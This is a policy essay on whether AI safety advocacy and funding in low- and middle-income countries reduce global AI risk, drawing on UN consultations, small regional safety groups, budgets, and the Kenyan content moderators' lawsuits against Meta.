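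The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 is a good precedent. It lets a country refuse imports of genetically modified organisms even when the evidence of harm is incomplete. Developing countries pushed hard for it against the main grain exporters. The United States never joined, but American exporters must still follow the import rules of countries that did.

Developing countries also won a major concession in negotiations over the ozone layer. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until richer members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund. They had leverage because their factories could have produced enough of the banned chemicals to offset much of the reduction by other countries.

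Votes alone have achieved less. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that have them has joined it. Chesterman observes that countries more able to deploy autonomous weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments on them. In December 2023, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. India voted against it, along with Russia, so an LMIC with military ambitions may side with the powers that resist restraint.

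In the two successful cases, developing countries controlled something that others wanted, either entry to their markets or a promise not to produce. Most LMICs have no frontier training to give up, so they can bargain only with access to their markets. Brazil, India and Indonesia together have nearly two billion people. If they jointly refused to admit AI services that had not passed a test for dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason to run the test. The rule would not cover downloaded models, and the three governments would risk losing the access to AI services that they are anxious to keep.

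Hosting a summit gives a government influence over the agenda, but the host may not use it for safety. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* says India's summit appeared to continue the concepts of the earlier French one, despite its Global Majority host. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, thinks the programme was so broad and fragmented that it was hard to build a coalition around anything. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) says that global AI summits often resemble trade shows and that civil society has limited ability to shape their outcomes.

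The UN also has difficulty with private companies. Chesterman notes that in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, governments committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

A crisis could change this. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions usually require one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance: How a crisis could lead to global coordination*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), centres on the same idea. If they are right, advocacy in an LMIC could appear useless for years and then become valuable within weeks, because a government that already had a prepared official and a draft rule could act when the crisis came. A donor could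 not know beforehand in which countries this would happen.

### Who does this work

Most groups working on advanced AI risk in LMICs are small and new. Many raise money on Manifund, a website where donors pick individual projects.

The ILINA Program in Nairobi is the most explicit about catastrophic risk. Cecil Abungu, listed first on the paper above, coordinates it. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asked for research on how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks and what levers they could use. Its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* is closer to practical policy and includes projects that guide African policymakers towards AI safety objectives. In a funding appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA seeks a $12,000 stipend for each fellow and says it has helped Africans join leading AI governance organisations.

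AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI, which includes the safety of systems with many interacting AI agents, in Cape Town in early 2026. According to Manifund's funding appeal, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, more than 1,000 people applied and each place cost about $20,500, of which 46% was the fellow's stipend. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows but had money for only six at the time of the appeal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten took part.

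The Global Center on AI Governance is larger and has a different purpose. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a team of 13 whose mission is to reduce inequalities that AI makes worse. Canadian and British public money pays for its main projects. It has also worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. The data protection authorities may one day have to investigate both companies, so the partnerships are a possible conflict of interest.

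The centre also helps lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, published by the Canadian agency IDRC, calls it the first of twelve university labs in IDRC's African network to focus on policy and governance. The UK government, which funds the hub jointly with IDRC, says it will help Africans detect and address AI-related harms and take part in global rule-making. In UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, the hub's co-leader Jonathan Shock says that much of the world's safety work has focused on existential risks, and draws attention to neglected problems in Africa. Donors may therefore find that an organisation with "AI safety" in its name does not work on the risks that frontier developers create.

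AI Safety Asia, which began in 2024, works mainly by bringing officials together. It asked for $60,000 to hold a 55-minute ministerial session on AI crises at the Indian summit, followed by two or three private calls and a short memo. The same sum would fund five ILINA stipends. Its RAISE SEA project takes leaders through scenarios such as accidents with misaligned AI, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025). The organisation also held six roundtables that informed Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, a report on 11 countries.

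The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub is the largest AI safety group in Latin America, with a couple of hundred members. It runs courses and workshops, and its members have published research on monitoring the reasoning of AI models and on making tests for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse more robust. In Brazil, AI Safety Brazil works on risks ranging from bias to catastrophe, and CEGIA tries to bring AI safety into policy debates. Two of the region's best-known programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

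| Organisation | Published staff or members | Published funding |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | No total | $79,950 short of its current goal |
| AI Safety South Africa, according to Manifund | Four named staff | $117,000 from Open Philanthropy; $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Global Center on AI Governance | 13 | Several public, corporate and charitable funders |
| AI Safety Asia | No total | $60,000 sought for one project |
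| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | About 200 members, mostly volunteers | No total |

Nepal and Nigeria have smaller groups. AI Safety Nepal combines research with local teaching. ASH Nigeria, which has six leaders, wants strong African representation at the 2027 summit in Geneva. It expects governments to negotiate the rules for advanced AI there, which is optimistic because no earlier summit produced a binding rule.

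Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded work in both rich and poor countries, so its grants allow a rough comparison. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a single grant of about $1.65 million to a research centre in London. That is 14 times what the foundation gave AI Safety South Africa and around twice what it has probably given to safety groups in all of Latin America. Safety work in South Africa and Latin America is clearly neglected compared with similar work in London, though it may also be less useful.

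### Whether one submission can change a ministry's view

Podar argues that small interventions can shape policy because so few people take part, and that a single well-argued submission can change how a ministry perceives the risks. He had worked on recommendations for governments and institutions in Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia and elsewhere. Some of the consultations drew fewer than ten public submissions, while the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI action plan in 2025. One draft policy was written on the mistaken assumption that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

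His evidence shows little competition for officials' attention. It includes no case of a ministry changing its policy after reading a submission, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a group concerned about catastrophic AI risk achieving this in any LMIC. The correction about the treaty would be a good candidate if the final text had changed and the ministry had said why.

Most of the published achievements are about access. Manifund's *Learn Launch* describes how Nigerian organisers held the country's first AI safety summit, with a keynote by the head of the national IT agency. That would be difficult for a new group in Washington, but a speech doesn't commit an agency to anything. The Global Center on AI Governance reports 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts, and citations in 97 independent sources. AI Safety Asia set itself a more useful test, which was whether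 governments or institutions would help design three or four concrete proposals after its summit session, at least one of them with the confirmed support of a senior decision-maker.

The lack of a documented success is only moderate evidence against the claim, because officials rarely say whose submission persuaded them and most of these groups are only a few years old. Still, evidence of success would be easy to collect. An advocate could publish the draft policy, the submission and the final text side by side, then ask an official what prompted each change. Donors could make this a condition of their next grant.

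Easy influence also has drawbacks. If one good submission can sway a ministry, a technology company's submission can sway it the next year. A ministry may also accept a recommendation without carrying it out. Lesotho, one of the countries Podar worked on, similarly left its data protection law without a regulator.

Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, so an advocate with $100,000 would have less than a thousandth of the industry's budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of good work has a 20% chance of changing a rule in a small ministry but only a 0.5% chance in Brussels. Success is then 40 times as likely at the ministry, so the ministry is the better choice if its rule would reduce risk by more than a fortieth as much as the EU's. If there is only a 25% chance that anyone enforces the ministry's rule, while the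 EU is certain to enforce its own, that threshold rises to a tenth.

A country without a large data centre would fall far short of a tenth on frontier training, but East Timor could easily exceed a tenth on scam centres, because EU rules will not close the compounds there.

### Few jobs, little leverage, and people who leave

People who work on AI safety in Latin America openly acknowledge the limits of their work. The region's countries mostly use AI built elsewhere, so they have little say over who gets access to models, how much compute is available, or the terms on which companies deploy their systems. No Latin American government runs a working AI safety institute. Two Brazilian think tanks have proposed one, but the proposed institute has no legal mandate or budget. Some Latin Americans in the field think the strongest opportunities are still in the United States, China, the United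 Kingdom and the EU.

There are also few jobs for the people these programmes train. Latin American universities have good machine learning groups, but none has a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety. Researchers in Buenos Aires do much of their work in weekend hackathons, which makes it hard to build a long research programme. Funding is precarious too. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 removed a major source of it, and several projects in LMICs slowed down or stopped. Relying on American philanthropy also makes local institutions wary, because they don't want to look like branches of a foreign movement.

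Many of the best people therefore leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, though this covers all countries, not just poor ones. Whether this is a problem depends on the aim. If a Kenyan fellow joins a good research institute in London, the world may gain a safety researcher, but Kenya still has nobody to inspect a model. ILINA's record of placing Africans in leading organisations is stronger evidence that it finds talented people than that it builds governance capacity in Africa.

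Emigration can also reduce the benefit to the world. The strongest candidates might have found a job abroad without the fellowship, and a few people who became interested in AI through safety programmes have gone on to help make models more capable.

Low costs may not last either. ILINA paid its fellows $3,500 each in 2024 and is now asking for more than three times as much so that its stipends match those of similar fellowships. A programme that competes with organisations in London and San Francisco for people will eventually have to pay closer to their rates.

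Some research is easier to do well in these countries. Adan expects them to contribute expertise on problems that are less common in rich countries, and language is the clearest example. Safeguards tend to work less well in languages with little training data, and fixes developed in English often don't work in them. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a set of English and Portuguese prompts that attack different minority groups. They found that how often a model refuses can change sharply depending on which group the prompt targets. Nobody has built a comparable test for any Indigenous language of Latin America.

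Such tests can protect people everywhere, because anyone with a translation tool could exploit a weakness in Quechua. They help only if developers act on the results, and developers could also hire Quechua speakers themselves. But this research doesn't require the Peruvian government to have inspectors, so the doubts about premises 3 and 4 don't apply to it.

### When a marginal grant does more in an LMIC

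Money or a year of work should go to an LMIC when the country hosts a relevant activity, or soon will, and its government could do something about it. Malaysia meets both conditions for restricted chips, and East Timor meets them for organised fraud. A country with no such activity may deserve help for its own sake, but a donor who cares mainly about global risk should spend the money elsewhere.

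A country should also have a pending decision that advocates can influence. Brazil is probably the best current example in Latin America. Its lower house could still weaken the parts of its AI bill that apply to frontier models. Brazil also has a large market, and the bill could give it a safety institute with its own budget. It is less neglected than Lesotho, since the bill has already had about a dozen public hearings, but a change in Brazil would affect far more people and be more likely to last.

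Advocacy requires a government that wants the result, or at least does not profit from the problem, and someone who stays after the grant ends. Funding a salary for three years at a local university or regulator is likely to have a more lasting effect than spending the same amount on three conferences.

The value of advocacy in an LMIC depends as much on the alternatives elsewhere as on the country itself, and those alternatives can change quickly. In March 2026, Chatham House wrote that the United States preferred to shield its AI industry from any regulation. Chesterman reports that cybersecurity concerns later led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, although the arrangement was voluntary and the tests were classified. Someone already working in Washington could try to make those tests stronger or compulsory, and success would affect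 several frontier developers at once. Very few opportunities in an LMIC are as valuable. Beijing may matter nearly as much, but a 2017 law puts foreign non-profits there under police supervision, so an outside donor can fund little direct advocacy.

The best place for an advocate to work can differ from the best place for a donor to give. A donor can send $100,000 to Washington as easily as to Nairobi, but a Kenyan lawyer who knows the officials at her country's data protection authority can't use those relationships to lobby the US Congress, and she may not get a visa. She could reasonably spend the year working in Nairobi even if the donor's next grant should go to Washington.

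## What lower-income countries want and what they could lose

The officials a foreign donor hopes to persuade have their own priorities. The broadest recent evidence of these comes from the more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue of July 2026. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first and that most other groups put safety first.

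Many of the organisations that ranked safety first are probably in LMICs, since *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The governments in the ranking weren't all from LMICs, because the EU was also preparing a submission, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. The ranking therefore doesn't mean that poor countries want capacity and rich ones want safety.

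The ranking is also less precise than it sounds. The consultation form asked respondents to select the themes they considered urgent, so "first" may mean only that governments selected capacity-building most often. CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an international digital rights network, reproduce the form in their joint submission (CCG and GNI, 2026).

### Capacity to use AI and capacity to govern it

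A government that asks for capacity may want computers, inspectors or both. The United Nations described the capacity theme mainly as access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, so a government that selected it was mostly asking for help using AI.

The G77, a UN coalition of more than 130 mostly developing countries, argues that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" if help comes with them. It wants finance, infrastructure, training and technology on easier terms. In another statement, the G77 says developing countries should be able to "establish and scale their own AI capabilities". The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also requests national control over training data in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

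Other participants asked for governance capacity. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, want trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials, as well as testing tools. They write from Southeast Asia and say policymakers there have made little progress in discussing catastrophic risk because they are struggling to keep pace with foreign technology.

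| Request | Would it help a country use AI? | Would it help a country govern AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Finance for computing infrastructure (South Centre, G77) | Yes | Only if the regulator gets time on the computers |
| Technology on easier terms (G77) | Yes | Very little |
| National control of training data (South Centre) | Perhaps, if companies pay for the data | Yes for data, but not for finished models |
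| Trained regulators, judges and auditors (Bąk and colleagues) | Indirectly | Yes |
| Tests in local languages (Bąk and colleagues) | Yes, by showing which products work | Yes |

In the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs call for "capacity, not access alone" and list institutional capacity alongside computing power and data. Almost any government could agree with this, but it doesn't indicate how a donor should divide a budget between chips and inspectors.

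Governments in lower-income countries have good economic reasons to prioritize using AI. Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* reports World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in LMICs at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The technology could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, not far below the 18.7% in rich ones. Gordon LaForge of the think tank New America writes in Tech Policy Press that countries with advanced AI industries worry about misuse, while developing countries worry about "missed use".

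However, the two kinds of capacity can have opposite effects on global risk. In the earlier example with three invented countries, better governance in C reduced total risk by 0.003. If a donor instead helped C double its 1% share of the risky activity by taking share from A, without improving C's governance, total risk would rise by 0.007. A programme that included both projects as "capacity-building" could therefore increase total risk overall, even while making C richer.

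### What civil society groups and China propose

Three days before the Dialogue, two civil society coalitions published their own programme. Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) describes AI as a continuation of colonial patterns of development. According to the two coalitions, a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply undervalued labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They want the Dialogue to commit to five things:

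- end "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking such resources without giving communities a say or a fair share of the benefits;
- give countries common but differentiated responsibilities, so that all have duties but some have heavier ones;
- address the impunity of companies throughout the supply chains for data and AI;
- govern data in a way that makes the world more equal;
- invest in public computing power for the whole world.

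For the last of these, the coalitions propose a "CERN for AI", according to CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy. Like the European physics laboratory it is named after, it would be a shared facility, with a central hub and a network of research centres open to people from developing countries.

None of the five headings mentions loss of control or weapons. The third could still reduce these risks, because a company that has to pay for harm has more reason to test its models. Some civil society groups do not want AI to spread as fast as possible. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access is always good, without considering who profits or whether the technology works in development projects.

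China's offer to lower-income countries emphasizes development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which 143 countries co-sponsored. According to China Daily, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised at a 2025 event that Zambia helped to host to protect developing countries' rights to "develop and utilize AI on an equal footing". Hao and Liu, the Shanghai academics who defend this approach in ECNS, acknowledge safety concerns and cite China's own rules on generative AI, but they insist that safety must not become a pretext for cutting countries off from technology.

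The Chinese position appeals to governments that want to produce AI as well as buy it. It also addresses a well-founded fear of being cut off, since American export controls have restricted what other countries can buy. But the offer is mainly about relations between states. It promises governments training and an equal right to develop AI, whereas the two coalitions want people to be able to hold companies, including Chinese ones, to account.

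### Cost: scarce officials and remote risks

Governments with few officials and little money have to take time from other work to deal with AI safety. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries' representatives could attend the Dialogue. A ministry that needs help paying for a flight to Geneva would also find it hard to employ a specialist in frontier models.

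Money is getting scarcer for lower-income countries. A column in The Business Times cites a World Bank finding that, between 2022 and 2024, developing countries repaid $741 billion more on their foreign debt than they received in new finance. Latif (2026) reports in *What the India AI summit taught us* that aid from OECD donors fell by 6% in real terms in 2024 and that the OECD expected a further fall of 9% to 17% in 2025. Together, the two falls would reduce aid by 14% to 22% in two years.

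In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a piece for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) warns that high debt leaves governments little room for costly AI industrial policies. He recommends that they improve governance and help businesses use AI productively. This only partly supports the objection, because he is writing about building an industry. A small regulator costs far less than a subsidised data centre, and some of its work would count as the better governance he recommends.

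Staff time may be the bigger constraint. Suppose a ministry has five people who understand AI. If one spends the year on frontier-model risks, the ministry loses a fifth of the expertise it could have used to check the software its hospitals are about to buy.

Wiaterek and colleagues give the best reply, arguing that safety and security help countries adopt technology. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, and blame failures of this kind on neglect of local risks. They also cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users.

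M-PESA supports their case for security more than it supports new laws. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 with a letter of no objection, years before the country had detailed rules for mobile payments. Officials examined the product and watched how it developed, an approach that a ministry with five specialists could realistically follow.

Some of Wiaterek and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They repeat an estimate that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. Africa's combined GDP was more than $2.5 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of it. They also say that trust in AI is already high among people in the Global Majority, but *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) cites a 2021 poll in which distrust was highest in lower-income countries. If the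 poll is right, the case for safety spending is stronger than Wiaterek and colleagues suggest, because there is more distrust to overcome.

Their reply works for spending that also protects residents. For example, a team that repairs a ministry's systems after an attack can also preserve evidence for foreign police. The reply doesn't work for a week-long conference on loss of control, so an advocate who wants officials to attend one should at least pay for someone to cover the officials' work.

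### Imposition: rules written for somewhere else

LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and only 7% from Latin America and Africa. He argues that model licensing or intrusive reporting requirements might suit the EU or China but could threaten human rights, hold back start-ups and slow adoption in Kenya or Brazil. The human rights concern is serious because a government that can demand to know who is training a model, and on what data, could use the same power against journalists or political opponents.

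Imported rules can also fail to match how foreign companies are organised. Anthony and colleagues point out that a multinational's regional offices mostly handle sales and local operations, while the teams responsible for trustworthy AI usually work at headquarters. A law that directed complaints to the local office would seem adequate but would send people to staff who couldn't help.

The obvious remedy is for local people to write the rules. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* reports that the Tech Global Institute asked for more recognition of policies from Latin America, Africa and Asia. Many governments have partly copied the EU's AI Act. Drafting rules locally takes longer, but the result is more likely to suit the country's existing regulators and courts.

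It may also leave out duties that mainly protect people abroad, which are what a foreign safety advocate cares about most. An advocate can argue openly for such duties, but officials who accept them only to please a donor will probably not enforce them. *The AI governance gaps in developing countries* acknowledges that its own recommendations carry a similar danger, since the resources and agendas of international supporters could recreate the exploitation that the essay opposes.

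Countries can also share the work with their neighbours. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* is about which AI capabilities a government with a fixed budget should build at home, pool with neighbours or buy. The same division makes sense for governance. Each country should set its own penalties, while a regional team could test products in local languages and foreign institutes could supply test results on dangerous capabilities.

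Five small Caribbean states have done something similar in telecommunications since 2000. Their joint authority, ECTEL, provides expertise and recommends policy, while a commission in each country issues the licences. If 14 Pacific states each hired three AI evaluators, they would employ 42 in total, but a joint team of ten might be enough because most of the states would be examining the same few foreign models.

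### Fairness: who creates the risk and who polices it

A handful of countries host the frontier developers, so governments elsewhere can reasonably ask why they should spend money on the dangers of frontier AI. The Global Digital Justice Forum, in its written submission to the United Nations, called for common but differentiated responsibilities to be a basic norm of AI governance. The phrase comes from environmental diplomacy. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that all states share a duty to protect the environment, but that rich countries have a special responsibility because they put pressure on the environment and have the resources to help.

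China makes this principle hard to apply to AI. If responsibility depends on who builds the most capable models, China should pay almost as much as the United States. But under the traditional division between developed and developing countries, it should receive help, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. China also usually negotiates alongside the G77, which would make it awkward for the group to ask it to pay.

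The best answer to the complaint is to pay countries for complying, as the Multilateral Fund does to protect the ozone layer, and to share the benefits. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. The South Centre wants such a fund to finance infrastructure. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026), the Global South Alliance also asks for a way to track the financing.

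Three billion dollars is less than half a percent of what the biggest American technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters this year. It is less clear who would pay. Latif says the United States has halved its aid budget, and Aneja and Gupta report that it stayed away from the Dialogue or took part only marginally.

The fund could also spend nearly everything on chips and courses. But 2% of it would be $60 million, the estimate given earlier for employing ten specialists in each of 120 countries for a year. Donors who care about enforcement would therefore need to persuade the fund's board to reserve only a small share for regulators, which would leave nearly all the money for chips and courses.

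In return for agreeing to investigate AI-assisted fraud, a government could also receive access to defensive models and the full results of foreign safety tests. Unlike a training course, this access would give the government something to lose by withdrawing.

The fairness objection affects premise 4, because a government that considers a request unfair may take the help and do as little as possible. Weak governance can still be harmful even if the objection is right, since a country with a just complaint about frontier developers can also host scam centres that rob people abroad.

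### What weak rules cost at home

*The AI governance gaps in developing countries* warns of exploitation, which can reinforce itself because companies that profit from weak data rules may lobby to keep them weak. But the essay's examples show quite different problems.

Huawei has built 70% of Africa's 4G networks, according to the essay, and the Kenyan government made it principal adviser on a national technology plan. That position gives Huawei influence over its customers' decisions, but this alone doesn't prove it has harmed anyone.

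The essay reports that the Chinese company ZTE supplied infrastructure that let Ethiopia's government monitor opposition activists and journalists. The government was the customer, so giving it more technical capacity could have made the abuse worse. Independent courts and a free press would have been more useful than a larger ministry.

Free Basics, a Facebook app that gave people free access to a limited set of websites, had a different outcome. According to the essay, the app collected information about its users, who weren't told how Facebook would use it. In February 2016 India's telecommunications regulator banned companies from charging different prices for different online content, and Facebook withdrew the app there. The ban was an ordinary telecommunications rule, and India had a market that Facebook didn't want to abandon.

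Smaller countries worry more about losing investment. Anthony and colleagues note that governments may fear that protecting the public will drive companies away. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that countries could undercut one another with incentives for AI companies, and mentions a tax holiday for foreign cloud providers that runs until 2047. A government that competes this way can lose both tax revenue and the power to set conditions.

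### The moderators who sued Meta in Kenya

Cheap labour is the best-documented part of the exploitation argument. To teach AI systems to recognise violence and sexual abuse, people have to read or watch examples and label them. Anthony and colleagues describe contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, often with little or no access to counselling.

Sama, an American outsourcing company, employed people in Nairobi to do two kinds of this work. Some took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling disturbing text for OpenAI, which used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. Others removed harmful posts from Facebook for its parent company, Meta.

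In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta over his pay, his working conditions and the treatment of workers who tried to organise. More than 180 moderators brought a second case in 2023, after Sama decided to stop moderating content and told them they would lose their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, because it was a foreign company and Sama was the employer.

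The employment court rejected that argument in both cases. In June 2023 a judge also provisionally found that Meta was the moderators' primary employer, and ordered the companies to provide medical and psychological care. Meta appealed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go ahead in Kenya. That December, lawyers submitted a psychiatrist's medical reports diagnosing more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. The courts had still not decided whether the companies owed them compensation.

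The appeal ruling matters beyond these workers because foreign companies often use contractors to distance themselves from legal responsibility. The judges relied on Kenya's constitution and employment law, without needing an AI statute, which fits the Bennett School's point that different institutions can do the same job.

The government was less keen on such lawsuits. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that his government had changed the law so that nobody could take outsourcing companies to court again. He appears to have meant a bill that had not yet become law, which would make the contractor responsible for its workers' claims and protect the foreign client. Kenya's judges could hold Meta to account, but the president feared losing the jobs, so the obstacle was again partly a lack of political will.

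Companies can also move this work between countries far more easily than frontier training, because labelling doesn't need a large data centre. By April 2025 journalists had found people in Accra, Ghana, moderating Meta's content for another contractor, and lawyers were preparing a new case there.

Suppose a labour ministry is considering a rule that would raise the pay of a company's 1,000 workers from $2 to $3 an hour, and each works 2,000 hours a year. The workers would gain $2 million a year if the company stayed, and lose $4 million a year if it left and they found no other work. On these figures, the rule is worth adopting if the chance of the company leaving is below one in three. A common standard for Kenya, Ghana and their neighbours would lower that chance, because the company would gain less by moving between them.

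Better protection for these workers would do almost nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it could still be worth paying for. The same is true of a regulator that tests diagnostic tools before hospitals rely on them or stops lenders from misusing customers' data. The value of these measures doesn't depend on the leaky-bucket argument's premises about cross-border leaks.

However, donors should judge such projects by a different comparison. Someone who funds labour inspectors in Nairobi for the workers' sake should ask whether the money would help people in Kenya more if spent on clinics or schools, not whether it would reduce global risk more if spent in Washington.
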